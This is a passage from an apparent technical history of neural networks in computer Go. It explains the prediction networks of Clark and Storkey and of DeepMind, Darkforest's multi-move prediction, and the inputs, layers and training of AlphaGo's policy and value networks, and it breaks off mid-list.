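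Accuracy is still a poor guide to strength when the networks receive different inputs. Clark and Storkey's 5-layer network, which did not receive previous moves, predicted 36.8% of professional moves and won 71% of its games against GNU Go under Chinese rules. DeepMind's 3-layer network with 128 filters predicted 48.0% of amateur moves and won 61.8%. The move predictor of the program Aya reached 38.8% and won 6%. Professional games are harder to predict, but the same design scores only about three points lower on them, which is too little to close these gaps. These results fit Clark and Storkey's suspicion that previous moves raise accuracy more than they improve play. Maddison and colleagues called the idea interesting, but neither group tested it by training one network with and without previous moves and comparing how the two versions played. The deep network that received previous moves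 was still clearly the stronger player.

Amateur games may also suit prediction without search because strong amateurs' choices seem to depend mostly on patterns that a network can recognise without reading ahead. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) trained a small add-on to correct the predictions of KataGo's human imitation network, with or without the results of a KataGo search. The search results reduced the prediction error for professional moves by about 2%, for games from 2014 and 2015 as well as from 2025, but made no measurable difference for KGS amateurs of 5 dan and above. However, Carlson's training sets for Go were small, with 40,000 to 249,000 moves each.

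The 12-layer network also did well against programs that searched. Fuego and Pachi, another free program, used Monte Carlo tree search with a fixed number of rollouts per move. When they used 10,000 rollouts, a search that visits some 2 million positions, the network won 47.4% of its games against Pachi and 23.3% against Fuego while evaluating only one position per move. When they used 100,000 rollouts, its win rate fell to 11.0% against Pachi and 12.5% against Fuego.

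### The first link to a tree search

Clark and Storkey ended their paper by suggesting that a GPU could run the network alongside a Monte Carlo tree search to guide which moves the search explored. DeepMind's group had already tried this.

The 12-layer network was too slow for a tree search to wait for it at every new position. It needed 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, and smaller batches took almost as long. The search ran about 47,000 rollouts per second on the same computer and would have lost nearly all of them by waiting.

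The group therefore ran the search and the network in parallel. When the search adds a position to its tree, it also queues the position for the network and continues with ordinary Go heuristics. Once 128 positions have gathered, the program sends them to the GPU. It stores the network's move probabilities with those positions, and later simulations use them to decide which moves to try. The program processes positions in order of arrival because the oldest tend to be closest to the root and influence the most simulations.

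About 7,000 rollouts run while the GPU processes one batch, and none of them can use that batch's results. A search of 100,000 rollouts takes about two seconds, and the GPU can process at most 1,800 positions in that time.

Even so, the combined program beat the network alone in 86.7% of games with 100,000 rollouts per move and in 67.6% with 10,000, leads of about 325 and 130 Elo points. The group did not test it against Pachi or Fuego, so the experiment shows only that search could correct many of the network's mistakes. The rollouts were very simple and used only 3 × 3 patterns of stones.

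### Darkforest and longer predictions

In November 2015, Yuandong Tian of Facebook AI Research and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University presented a Go program called Darkforest in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. Its network had 12 layers, like DeepMind's, but with 384 filters in every layer after the first. They trained it on four GPUs for about two weeks, and it predicted 57.1% of KGS moves.

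Adding more layers no longer helped. A version with 512 filters reached 57.3% with 12 layers, but only 56.6% with 16 and 56.4% with 17. Plain stacks of layers become harder to train as they get deeper. Tian and Zhu also tried residual networks, which had just solved this problem in image recognition, and found that they learned faster, but the published results came from the plain design.

Their main idea was to predict several moves at once. Given a position, the network outputs one set of probabilities for the player's next move, another for the opponent's reply, and a third for the player's move after that. The training error adds up one term for each:

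error = −log p₁ − log p₂ − log p₃,

where each p is the probability that the network gave to the move that actually followed. In play, the program uses only the first set. The extra targets are there to make the network learn where the game is heading as well as which point looks natural now.

Predicting two or three moves instead of one hardly changed accuracy on the next move, but it raised the win rate against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts by 10 to 15 percentage points. Predicting more than three moves added little. Tian and Zhu measured the training signal in each layer and found that predicting more moves made it up to 2.4 times as strong near the output but barely changed it near the input. They concluded that the conflicting parts of the signal cancel out in the lower layers, leaving the most useful part, but they did not test this explanation.

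Tian and Zhu released three versions. The first, darkforest, was trained on KGS games to predict one move. The second, darkfores1, was trained on professional games to predict three moves and used a few more input planes. The third, darkfores2, was the same network as darkfores1 after a more careful final stage of training. None of them used search. The table gives the share of games each version won, as reported in the February 2016 revision of the paper, after they had fixed several bugs.

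| Network without search | Pachi, 10,000 rollouts | Pachi, 100,000 rollouts | Fuego, 10,000 rollouts | Fuego, 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 12 layers (2014) | 47.4% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 12.5% |
| darkforest | 71.5% | 27.3% | 84.5% | 56.7% |
| darkfores1 | 88.7% | 59.0% | 93.2% | 78.0% |
| darkfores2 | 94.3% | 72.6% | 98.5% | 89.7% |

These rows differ in several ways, so the table does not show how much the longer predictions contributed. Size clearly mattered, since a version of Darkforest with 144 filters per layer, and about as many weights as DeepMind's network, performed similarly to that network. Against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, this smaller Darkforest won 43.3% of games when Pachi could also think during its opponent's turn and 55.7% when it could not, while DeepMind's network won 47.4%. The Fuego columns also compare different versions of that program. Games against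 Fuego 1.1 at ten seconds per move give a fairer comparison. Clark and Storkey's networks won 12% to 14% of these, DeepMind's won 33% (against a faster computer), and darkfores2 won 93%.

Games against people on the KGS server measured strength more directly. The server ranked darkforest between 1 kyu and 1 dan, darkfores1 at 2 dan and darkfores2 at 3 dan. If Clark and Storkey's estimate of 4 or 5 kyu for their network was right, networks without search had gained six or seven ranks in about a year.

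Tian and Zhu then added a tree search that waits for the network's output at each new position, whereas DeepMind's search did not wait. This leaves time for far fewer rollouts, but the search has the network's move probabilities for every position in the tree. The program takes moves in order of probability, highest first, until their total exceeds 80% or it reaches a fixed maximum number of moves. If the leading moves have 45%, 25%, 15% and 5%, for example, it keeps only the first three. The UCT rule then chooses among them without using their probabilities.

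With only 1,000 rollouts and at most 20 moves considered per position, the search beat the darkforest network alone in 84.8% of games. With at most three moves, it won 91.6%. With the stronger darkfores2, the search won 62.8% and 79.2% of games against the network alone, a smaller gain because darkfores2 made fewer mistakes for the search to correct. Considering fewer moves let the search look further ahead, but the program could then never find a saving move that the network had ranked too low. On KGS, Tian and Zhu raised the limit from three moves to five after move 140.

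This version, darkfmcts3, used 44 GPUs and 75,000 rollouts per move. It ranked 5 dan on KGS, matching the best programs of the time apart from AlphaGo. A larger version came third in the KGS computer Go tournament in January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram, after a fault in its time management made it lose a game it was winning against Zen. Darkfmcts3 won one game and lost one against a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it four handicap stones. Crazy Stone had needed the same handicap for its win in 2013.

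### Judging the position

The deep networks were all weak at judging the life and death of groups. DeepMind's network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group would survive. Darkforest was good at whole-board play but sometimes failed to make two eyes or lost a race to capture. On rare occasions it lost stones in a ladder. Tian and Zhu thought ladders were too rare in actual games for the network to learn the pattern, and added a separate search for them. Even with tree search, Darkforest sometimes played elsewhere when a local fight needed an answer.

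A tree search can catch such mistakes only if it evaluates the resulting position as bad, and the networks could not help with that. A policy network compares the legal moves with each other, and its probabilities add up to 1 whether the player is winning easily or has already lost. The programs therefore still relied on rollouts to judge positions. Tian and Zhu tried to improve their rollouts with learned patterns that predicted 25.1% of expert moves, but their program played better with Pachi's hand-written rules. They concluded that prediction accuracy is a crude measure, because some moves matter far more than others.

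In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Silver says that the project began by asking whether deep learning could predict the winner from the stones on the board and identify good moves. A network that reached amateur dan level just by looking at a position would be the sign to "hit the accelerate button". By the end of 2015, published work had shown that deep networks could identify good moves, but no published network could reliably judge who was winning on the full board. NeuroGo, an earlier attempt, had reached only about 13 kyu.

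Tian and Zhu trained a version of their network to predict the final territory as well as the next moves, much as Schraudolph and colleagues had done on the small board, but they used the territory prediction only to speed up learning. They left a network that evaluates the position, which they called a critic, for future work. DeepMind already had such a network, which had helped AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, a month before the first version of the Darkforest paper. The public learned of it only on 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo*.

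## AlphaGo's policy networks, 2015

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy networks before its value network, because the value network learned from games they had played. Silver and colleagues describe two policy networks with the same inputs and layers. The supervised network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, as the 2014 network had. The second network began as a copy of the first and improved through reinforcement learning, using the results of its own games. The copy became by far the stronger player, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the original.

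### The 48 input planes

Ordinary program code computes 48 feature planes for each position, using only the rules of Go and the record of the game:

| Feature | Planes | What it tells the network |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | Whether the point holds a stone of the player to move, an opposing stone or nothing |
| Ones | 1 | Nothing about the position: the value is 1 at every point |
| Turns since | 8 | How recently a player moved there |
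| Liberties | 8 | How many liberties the chain on that point has |
| Capture size | 8 | How many opposing stones a move there would capture |
| Self-atari size | 8 | How many of the player's own stones a move there would expose to capture |
| Liberties after the move | 8 | How many liberties the new stone's chain would have |
| Ladder capture | 1 | Whether a move there captures stones in a ladder |
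| Ladder escape | 1 | Whether a move there rescues stones from a ladder |
| Sensibleness | 1 | Whether a move there is legal and does not fill the player's own eye |
| Zeros | 1 | Nothing about the position: the value is 0 at every point |

When a feature is a count, each value has its own plane. The stones of a chain with three liberties have a 1 in the third liberty plane and a 0 in the other seven, and the eighth plane covers eight liberties or more. A single plane containing the count would hold the same information, but any filter that used it would have to weigh six liberties twice as heavily as three. Separate planes let the network learn a weight for each count, which is useful because a second liberty can save a chain, while a seventh hardly matters.

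The stone planes describe the board from the point of view of the player to move. AlphaGo's policy network therefore needs only one set of output probabilities, where the 2014 network had two, and a shape learned from Black's moves also helps it predict White's. Only the value network has a plane for the colour to move, so the policy network has no direct information about who will receive the 7.5 points of komi.

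Capture size, self-atari size and liberties after the move describe the board one move ahead. (A chain is in atari when it has one liberty left, and a self-atari is a move that puts the player's own stones in atari.) To work these out itself, a network would have to join the new stone to its neighbours, remove any captured stones and count again, which exact code does quickly and without error. For example, connecting two chains with two liberties each can produce a chain that still has only two, because both chains lose the point that the new stone fills.

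The plane of ones marks the edge of the board, because every real point has a 1 in it and the zero padding outside has a 0. The three stone planes together hold the same information, since every real point has a 1 in exactly one of them, but the plane of ones supplies it directly. The eye filter from the earlier worked example can use this plane if it has a weight of 1 on the four neighbours in the plane of the player's stones, −1 on the same neighbours in the plane of ones, and a bias of 1. An eye then scores 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 in the middle of the board, 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 on the side and 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 in the corner. Clark and Storkey's edge plane did the same job with the ones and zeros exchanged.

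The plane of zeros has no effect on the network's output, because any weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to a filter's sum. Training never changes those weights for the same reason. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on game programs, explains both constant planes as a way of showing the network the size of the board, but the plane of zeros cannot do this because the padding is also zeros. AlphaGo therefore had at most 47 useful planes, and the plane of zeros may have been included only to round the number up to 48.

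### Thirteen layers

The policy network has thirteen layers. The first pads the board with two lines of zeros on each side, to 23 × 23 points, and applies 5 × 5 filters. The next eleven pad their input with one line of zeros on each side and apply 3 × 3 filters. All twelve use a rectifier and output a 19 × 19 grid. The version that played Fan Hui had 192 filters in each of these layers.

The last layer has a single 1 × 1 filter, which combines the 192 values at each point into one score:

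z_i = w₁h₁(i) + w₂h₂(i) + … + w₁₉₂h₁₉₂(i) + b_i,

where h₁(i) to h₁₉₂(i) are the outputs of the twelfth layer at point i. The 192 weights are the same everywhere on the board, but each point has its own bias b_i, as in Sutskever and Nair's network of 2008. The 2014 network had such biases in its hidden layers as well. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₃₆₁)).

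If only three moves were possible and their scores were 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The network has no output for passing because DeepMind removed all passes from the training games.

With 192 filters per layer, the weights add up as follows:

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 points × 48 planes × 192 filters | 230,400 |
| 2 to 12 | 11 layers × (3 × 3 points × 192 planes × 192 filters) | 11 × 331,776 = 3,649,536 |
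| 13 | 1 × 1 point × 192 planes × 1 filter | 192 |
| All layers | | 3,880,128 |

The biases add a few thousand more parameters. The network applies almost all of its weights at each of the 361 points, so one evaluation takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. That is a little more than twice the 630 million that the 12-layer network of 2014 took, according to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

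The receptive field is 5 + 11 × 2 = 27 points wide, as in the 12-layer network of 2014. It is wider than the board but reaches only 13 lines in each direction from its centre, and a corner is 18 lines from the opposite edge. The output at a corner therefore depends on a 14 × 14 square, or 54% of the board, and a stone in the opposite corner cannot affect it directly. Only the outputs in the central 9 × 9 square depend on every point.

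### Why the program computed ladders for the network

Ladders are the clearest case where this limit matters. Suppose a ladder starts on the second line in one corner and the defender has a stone in its path on the 16th line, on the far side of the board. That stone decides whether the ladder works, but it is 14 lines away, one line too far to affect the network's output at the start of the ladder.

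The program plays out each ladder in ordinary code and writes the result into the ladder plane at the point where the ladder begins. Playing out a ladder is quick because neither side has many sensible moves at any step. The ladder plane lets a distant stone affect the network's output at a point too far away for the stone to influence through the filters.

The 2014 researchers, who had only the ladder capture plane, reported that it gave "a small performance benefit" on average and expected similar results without it. DeepMind's published tests of AlphaGo do not separate the ladder planes from the others. An average over many positions is a poor measure of how much the planes help with ladders, though, because ladders decide few moves and a mistake in one can lose the game.

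Later programs without ladder planes had difficulty learning ladders. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's version of October 2017, received only the stone positions and the colour to move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders much later in training than other basic ideas, although they are among the first things beginners learn. The program in *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of DeepMind's later methods, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Yet late in training it still made mistakes on a set of 100 ladder positions, and quadrupling the size of its search reduced these mistakes without eliminating them. Its makers suspect that convolutional networks lack the right built-in structure for ladders and memorise particular cases instead. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play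 Learning in Go* (2019), kept computed ladder planes in its inputs.

### Training on human games

DeepMind trained the supervised network on the 29.4 million KGS positions, this time setting aside one million as a test set. The AlphaGo paper describes the players as 6 to 9 dan, whereas the 2014 paper described players of varying ranks. The new network has no input planes for rank. In 35.4% of the games, one player received a handicap.

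For each training step, the computer drew 16 positions at random and changed the weights σ by

Δσ = (α / 16) × the sum over the 16 positions of ∂ log p_σ(a | s) / ∂σ,

where p_σ(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the human's move a in position s, and α is the step size. The derivative gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the logarithm of that probability most quickly. Raising log p is the same as lowering the error −log p that the 2014 groups used.

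If p is the probability the network gives the human's move, the derivative of log p with respect to each of the 361 scores is 1 − p for the human's move and, for any other move, minus that move's own probability. If the network gave the human's move 10% and a rival move 60%, training pushes the first score up by 0.9 and the second down by 0.6. If the network already gave the human's move 95%, training pushes its score up by only 0.05. Positions that the network predicts badly therefore change the weights most.

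Training took 340 million steps, or about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The step size began at 0.003 and halved every 80 million steps, ending at about 0.0002. DeepMind included all eight rotations and reflections of every position, which gave about 227 million training examples. The network processed 5.4 billion examples in total, or about 24 passes through this set. The GPUs computed updates asynchronously, each from its own copy of the weights, which could be slightly out of date by the time the update arrived. The system discarded any update more than 100 steps old.

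The finished network with 192 filters predicted 58.0% of the moves in its training positions and 55.4% in the test positions. The gap of 2.6 percentage points means it had memorised some details of the training games. The 10-layer network of 2014 had a gap of only about half a point.

### The 57.0% network did not play

DeepMind's headline accuracy for the supervised network, 57.0%, is still repeated in textbooks, including *Learning to Play* (2026). It belongs to a different version, which had 256 filters and ran on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. The program mapped the eight sets of probabilities back to the original orientation and averaged them, which cancels some of the errors that depend on the board's orientation.

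Silver and colleagues tested each version in two ways. It played the 192-filter network without any search, and it replaced that network inside AlphaGo's search in games against the normal AlphaGo. All the versions in this table received the full 48 planes:

| Filters | Orientations averaged | Test accuracy | Games won without search | Games won inside the search | Milliseconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
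| 128 | 1 | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 |
| 192 (match version) | 1 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 |
| 256 | 1 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 |
| 256 | 2 | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 |
| 256 | 4 | 56.9% | 69% | 14% | 27.6 |
| 256 | 8 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 |

The most accurate version won 69% of its games when neither side searched, but only 5% when it was used inside the search. These win rates correspond to an Elo lead of about 140 points and a deficit of about 510. The network was almost certainly too slow for the search. Single-machine AlphaGo gave the policy network two of its eight GPUs and took five seconds per move in DeepMind's main tournament. In that time, two GPUs can evaluate about 2,100 positions at 4.8 milliseconds each, but only about 180 at 55.3 milliseconds. A search with so few evaluations has to use much cruder move probabilities for most of its tree.

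(The main text of the paper gives 3 milliseconds for the policy network, which is closer to the 128-filter version. It contrasts this with the 2 microseconds of the fast rollout policy, a much simpler predictor with an accuracy of 24.2%.)

Inside the search, speed and accuracy nearly balanced for the versions that used one orientation. The 128-filter network was much weaker on its own, but it won 53% of games inside the search, where it could evaluate about 70% more positions than the 192-filter match version in the same time. The 256-filter network won 55%. Silver and colleagues do not give the number of games. If each version played 200, each result would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so these three versions may be equally good. DeepMind does not explain why it chose 192 filters for the match, and by March 2016 it had moved to 256.

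Higher accuracy at predicting human moves did not always mean better play. Going from 192 to 256 filters raised accuracy by half a percentage point, and the larger network won 67% of its games against the smaller one without search. Averaging over eight orientations raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, but the win rate rose only to 69%. Averaging probably changes the network's first choice mainly where several moves are about equally good, so it matches the human move more often without avoiding many blunders.

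The network that beat Fan Hui was hardly more accurate than DeepMind's 12-layer network of 2014, which reached 55.2%. Silver and colleagues compared their 57.0% with Clark and Storkey's 44.4%, the best result another group had published when the AlphaGo paper was submitted in November 2015. That same month, Tian and Zhu reported 57.1% for Darkforest. When DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero's design with the 12-layer design in 2017, it gave the older network 55.9%, the 256-filter score for a single orientation. This figure is fairer because it does not depend on averaging over orientations.

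Symmetric filters, the other way to exploit the board's symmetry, had brought no gain in a 6-layer network in 2014, and the AlphaGo paper reports that they harm larger networks. During play, AlphaGo reduced the computation needed for averaging by picking one of the eight orientations at random for each evaluation and relying on the many evaluations in the search to even out the errors.

### What the inputs were worth

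DeepMind also trained 192-filter networks on fewer input planes, again measuring them against the match version:

| Planes | What they include | Test accuracy | Games won without search | Games won inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stones and the plane of ones | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | The above and the previous moves | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | The above and the liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
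| 48 | All planes | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

In 2014, Clark and Storkey suspected, without a test, that previous moves improve predictions more than play. This table shows they were right about play without search. Adding the previous moves raised accuracy by 7.1 points but the win rate by only five, from 25% to 30%, or about 45 Elo points. The liberty planes did not raise accuracy, but they increased the win rate to 38%. The last 28 planes, which describe captures, ladders and the results of moves, raised accuracy by 0.7 points and the win rate by another 12 points. The networks that averaged eight orientations show the same pattern without search, with win rates of 24%, 32% and 42% for 4, 12 and 20 planes.

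The previous moves helped far more inside the search, where they raised the win rate from 15% to 34%, or about 185 Elo points. This was a larger gain than from all the other added planes together. The reason is probably that the search needs the policy network mainly to include the strong moves among its candidates, and previous moves are good evidence of where the current fight is. The search can then reject the candidates that fail tactically, which a network playing alone cannot do.

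Every version of the network in the table took 4.8 milliseconds, however many planes it used, because the number of planes affects only the first layer, which holds 6% of the weights.

The main text compares an accuracy of 57.0% "using all input features" with 55.7% using only the stones and previous moves. The other input planes account for less than this 1.3-point difference, because the first network had 256 filters and the second had 192. Between networks of the same size, each evaluated with one board orientation, the difference is 0.7 points.

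### Learning from its own games

A network trained to predict human moves gains as much from matching a pointless exchange as from matching a brilliant move, and it never learns which of its choices lose games. The reinforcement learning stage therefore changed the goal from predicting human moves to winning.

The new network started with the weights of the supervised one and played whole games, drawing each move at random according to its probabilities. After each game, it adjusted its weights ρ with an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

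Δρ ∝ (∂ log p_ρ(a_t | s_t) / ∂ρ) × z_t,

where a_t is the move that the network chose at turn t, and z_t is +1 if the player at that turn went on to win and −1 if it lost. The derivative is the same as in the supervised stage, with the network's own move in place of the human's. A win makes every move that the winner played more likely, and a loss makes every move that the loser played less likely.

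Crediting every move with the game's result rewards mistakes in won games and punishes good moves in lost ones, but these errors average out over many games. Suppose that in similar positions the network plays move A half the time and wins 60% of those games, and plays move B the other half and wins 40%. In 100 games, A has 30 wins and 20 losses, a balance of +10, and B has 20 wins and 30 losses, a balance of −10. Training therefore raises the probability of A, although no single game showed that A was better.

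DeepMind reduced the noise further by replacing z_t with z_t − v(s_t), where v(s_t) is an estimate of the result before the move. If the player has a 90% chance of winning, the estimate is 0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1, so a win gives a factor of 0.2 and a loss gives −1.8. The average change stays the same, but games that go as expected have less influence. The estimate came from the value network, which DeepMind could train only after it had a reinforcement-learned policy to generate games. It therefore ran the whole training process twice, using zero as the estimate the first time and the value network the second. Silver and colleagues describe the gain as small.

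In each batch of games, the network played an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool to which DeepMind added the current weights every 500 batches. A network that always plays its latest version can learn to exploit that opponent's habits and lose other skills. The 1994 network similarly became worse against other programs after too many games against Wally.

DeepMind ran 10,000 batches of 128 games in one day on 50 GPUs, or about 15 games per second. The total of 1.28 million games was eight times the number in the KGS collection. The supervised stage had taken three weeks, but it had made the network strong enough that the results of its games were already informative.

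The reinforcement-learned network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which used 100,000 simulations per move and was ranked 2 dan on KGS. In the previous section's table, darkfores2 won 72.6% of its games against Pachi with the same number of simulations, though probably under different conditions.

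AlphaGo's supervised network was already much stronger than the 2014 network, which won 11% of its games against Pachi. In DeepMind's tournament, the supervised network won 55% of its games against Pachi without using search (95% confidence interval 47% to 62%), while Pachi used 400,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues compare the reinforcement learning network's 85% against Pachi with the 2014 network's 11%, and *Learning to Play* uses the same 11% to show how much reinforcement learning mattered. Measured from the supervised network's 55%, reinforcement learning added at most about 270 Elo points against Pachi, which agrees well with the games between the supervised and reinforcement learning networks.

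Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning teaching the network to put more probability on its top move. A network that samples its moves from its output probabilities will sometimes play one that it rates at 1%, and each such move can lose the game, so training penalises them. If the supervised network also sampled its moves in the games between the two, which the paper does not specify, it would have lost some of them through unlikely moves that a player always choosing the top move would avoid.

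### Why the search used the weaker network

AlphaGo's search uses the policy network to decide which moves to examine first. The supervised network did this better than the stronger reinforcement learning network, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the one best move. Silver and colleagues report neither an experiment to support this explanation nor how much better the supervised network did. *Learning to Play* also describes the explanation as speculation.

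A human-like spread of move probabilities plausibly lets the search correct the policy network early, while a very confident network can keep the search from trying a good move for most of the thinking time. The search adds a bonus to each move's average result, in proportion to the network's probability for the move, and the bonus shrinks as the search visits the move more often. Suppose the network's favourite has an average result of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to +1, and an untried move counts as 0. With the settings from the Fan Hui match, and ignoring all other moves, the search first tries a move with a probability of 5% after about 13 simulations if the favourite has 60%. If the favourite has 95% and the other move 0.1%, the search first tries the other move after about 1,800 simulations.

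The best outside evidence comes from other board games. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, trained two kinds of policy through self-play. One learned to copy how often a tree search visited each move, which keeps some probability on alternatives. The other learned to choose the moves with the best results, which made it more decisive. When the policies played each other without search, the decisive one was consistently at least as strong, and in many games clearly stronger. Inside a tree search, the more varied policy tended to do better. Over ten combinations of game and board size, it did better against a standard opponent in eight and equally well in two, although the gap was clear only in Gomoku (28% versus 18%) and Knightthrough (76.5% versus 63%). The policies were linear, and the search used them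 to play out the rest of the game rather than to choose which moves to search, so the result supports DeepMind's presumption only indirectly.

Silver and colleagues do not report a more direct test, which would have been to even out the reinforcement-learned probabilities before the search used them. AlphaGo already did this to the supervised network's probabilities with a softmax temperature, a setting that controls how strongly they favour the top moves. If the same adjustment had closed the gap for the reinforcement-learned network, overconfidence would have been the cause. If not, that network might have lost knowledge of good moves it no longer played.

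The stronger network was still useful, because a value network trained on its games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the supervised network. To judge a position, it helps to know who would win if strong players finished the game, and a lack of variety in their moves does much less harm there.

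## AlphaGo's value network, 2015

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Many researchers had considered this infeasible, and the strongest earlier Go programs used rollouts instead. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had learned such an estimate but reached only a weak amateur level. RLGO, by Silver and two colleagues, added up learned weights for every 3 × 3 pattern of stones on the board.

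Programmers could not write the knowledge down either. Even in chess, strong players often cannot explain how they judge a position. *Neural Networks for Chess* recounts that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder, asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves and was told, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

Judging a position also differs from choosing a move. The shapes near the last stone are often enough to choose a move, but the winner depends on the sum of all the local results on the board, and half a point can decide the game.

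### What the number means

The network's output v lies between −1 and 1, from the point of view of the player to move. It estimates the average result of many games continued from the position, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If the player would win a share p of those games, the average is

v = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

An output of 0 therefore means even chances, 0.3 means a 65% chance of winning, and −0.8 means 10%.

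The average depends on who plays the remaining moves. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position s under a policy p as

vᵖ(s) = E[z | s, both players choose their moves from p],

where z is the result and E is the average over all the ways the game might continue. They would have liked to know v\*(s), the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute it. They settled for the value under the reinforcement-learned policy, the strongest they had, and trained the network to approximate that.

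### The layers

The first twelve layers of the value network are almost the same as in the policy network. The rest turn the 19 × 19 grid into a single number:

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 points × 49 planes × 192 filters | 235,200 |
| 2 to 12 | 11 layers × (3 × 3 points × 192 planes × 192 filters) | 3,649,536 |
| 13 | 1 × 1 point × 192 planes × 1 filter | 192 |
| 14 | 361 points × 256 units | 92,416 |
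| Output | 256 units × 1 output | 256 |
| All layers | | 3,977,600 |

The AlphaGo paper describes layer 12 as "an additional convolution layer" without giving its size, so the table is based on the assumption that it matches the layers before it. The word "additional" is slightly misleading, because the policy network also has twelve layers of this kind before its final 1 × 1 filter. The value network's extra depth comes from its last two layers, which add only about 93,000 weights.

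The 49th input plane contains a 1 at every point if Black is to move and a 0 if White is. Without it, the input would not show which player receives the 7.5 points of komi. If the player to move will finish with 184 points against 177 before komi, a Black player would lose by half a point, but a White player would win by 14.5. The same arrangement of own and opposing stones can therefore have opposite values, and the network could not reliably distinguish the two cases without the colour. The policy network can omit this plane because the best move is usually the same for either colour.

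### How the whole board counts

After twelve convolutional layers, a value at a corner of the grid depends on only 14 × 14 points. That is usually enough to choose a move there, but the winner depends on all four corners.

Layer 13 first reduces the 192 values at each point to one, h(i). Layer 14 is fully connected, which means that each of its 256 units has a separate weight for every point on the board:

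u_j = max(0, w_{j,1}h(1) + w_{j,2}h(2) + … + w_{j,361}h(361) + b_j).

The output layer combines the units:

v = tanh(c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c₂₅₆u₂₅₆ + d).

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It leaves numbers near 0 almost unchanged and brings large positive or negative numbers close to 1 or −1, so tanh(0.1) is about 0.10 and tanh(3) is about 0.995.

These layers could count the score if, for example, h(i) were +1 at each point the player will own and −1 at each point the opponent will own. A unit with all its weights equal to 1 would then add up the player's lead, 184 − 177 = 7 in the example above. The convolutional layers could account for komi by using the colour plane to shift every h(i) by 7.5/361, or about 0.02, down for Black and up for White. The total would become −0.5 for Black or 14.5 for White, which are the correct margins. A rectifier sets negative totals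 to zero, so a second unit with all its weights equal to −1 has to measure how far the player is behind.

The training did not force h(i) to represent territory, because DeepMind gave the value network only the winner, whereas Schraudolph and colleagues had trained their 1994 network on the owner of every point. The 256 units could also learn more complicated combinations, such as ones that weight the corners differently from the centre.

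The single 1 × 1 filter keeps the fully connected layer small. Connecting all 192 planes directly to the 256 units would have taken 17.7 million weights, more than four times as many as the rest of the network. The drawback is that the fully connected layer receives only one number for each point on the board, instead of 192.

Later programs kept this ending and tried to improve on it. Cazenave, in *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, reasons that a win estimate resembles a sum over the board, so a network can average neighbouring points before the output. His value network averaged blocks of 2 × 2 points twice, which shrank the grid from 19 × 19 to 6 × 6. It won 70% of 200 games against his usual value network, with a file a third of the size. The two networks also differed in depth and width, so the result does not isolate the effect of averaging. The Facebook researchers had found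 that pooling made move prediction worse, so the result is consistent with pooling suiting win estimation better than move prediction.

### Training on results

Each training example consists of a position s and the result z of a game that passed through it. For a batch of m examples, training changes the weights θ by

Δθ = (α / m) × the sum over the m positions of (z − v_θ(s)) × ∂v_θ(s) / ∂θ,

where α is the step size. The factor z − v_θ(s) is the prediction error. If the network outputs 0.3 and the player wins, the error is 0.7 and the weights change so as to raise the output. If the player loses, the error is −1.3 and the output falls.

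These changes balance when the output equals the true average. If a player wins 65% of the games from a position, the wins contribute 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 upwards and the losses contribute 0.35 × 1.3 = 0.455 downwards, so an output of 0.3 stays where it is. The network can therefore learn probabilities from examples that contain only wins and losses, if it sees enough different games.

### Why human games were not enough

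DeepMind first trained the value network on the KGS games, which had worked well for the policy network. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual results) fell to 0.19 on the training positions but never below 0.37 on the test positions. Silver and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised the results of particular games.

The collection has 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 games, so about 184 positions share each result. The policy network has a separate target for each position, because the player chose a new move each time. The value network's target is the same for every position in a game, except that its sign changes when the turn passes.

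Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so they are nearly identical training examples. Suppose an unusual arrangement of stones appears in one corner at move 40 of a game that Black wins, and stays there until the end. About 150 training positions then contain the arrangement, and all of them are labeled as wins for Black. The network can reduce its error by learning to associate this corner with a Black win, even if Black won because of a fight on the other side of the board. With almost four million weights and only 160,000 results to fit, the network has enough capacity to learn such associations, which do not help it evaluate positions in new games.

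### One position from each game

DeepMind's remedy was to take only one position from each game, which required far more games than the KGS collection contained. The program generated them by self-play, in five steps:

1. It drew a random number U between 1 and 450.
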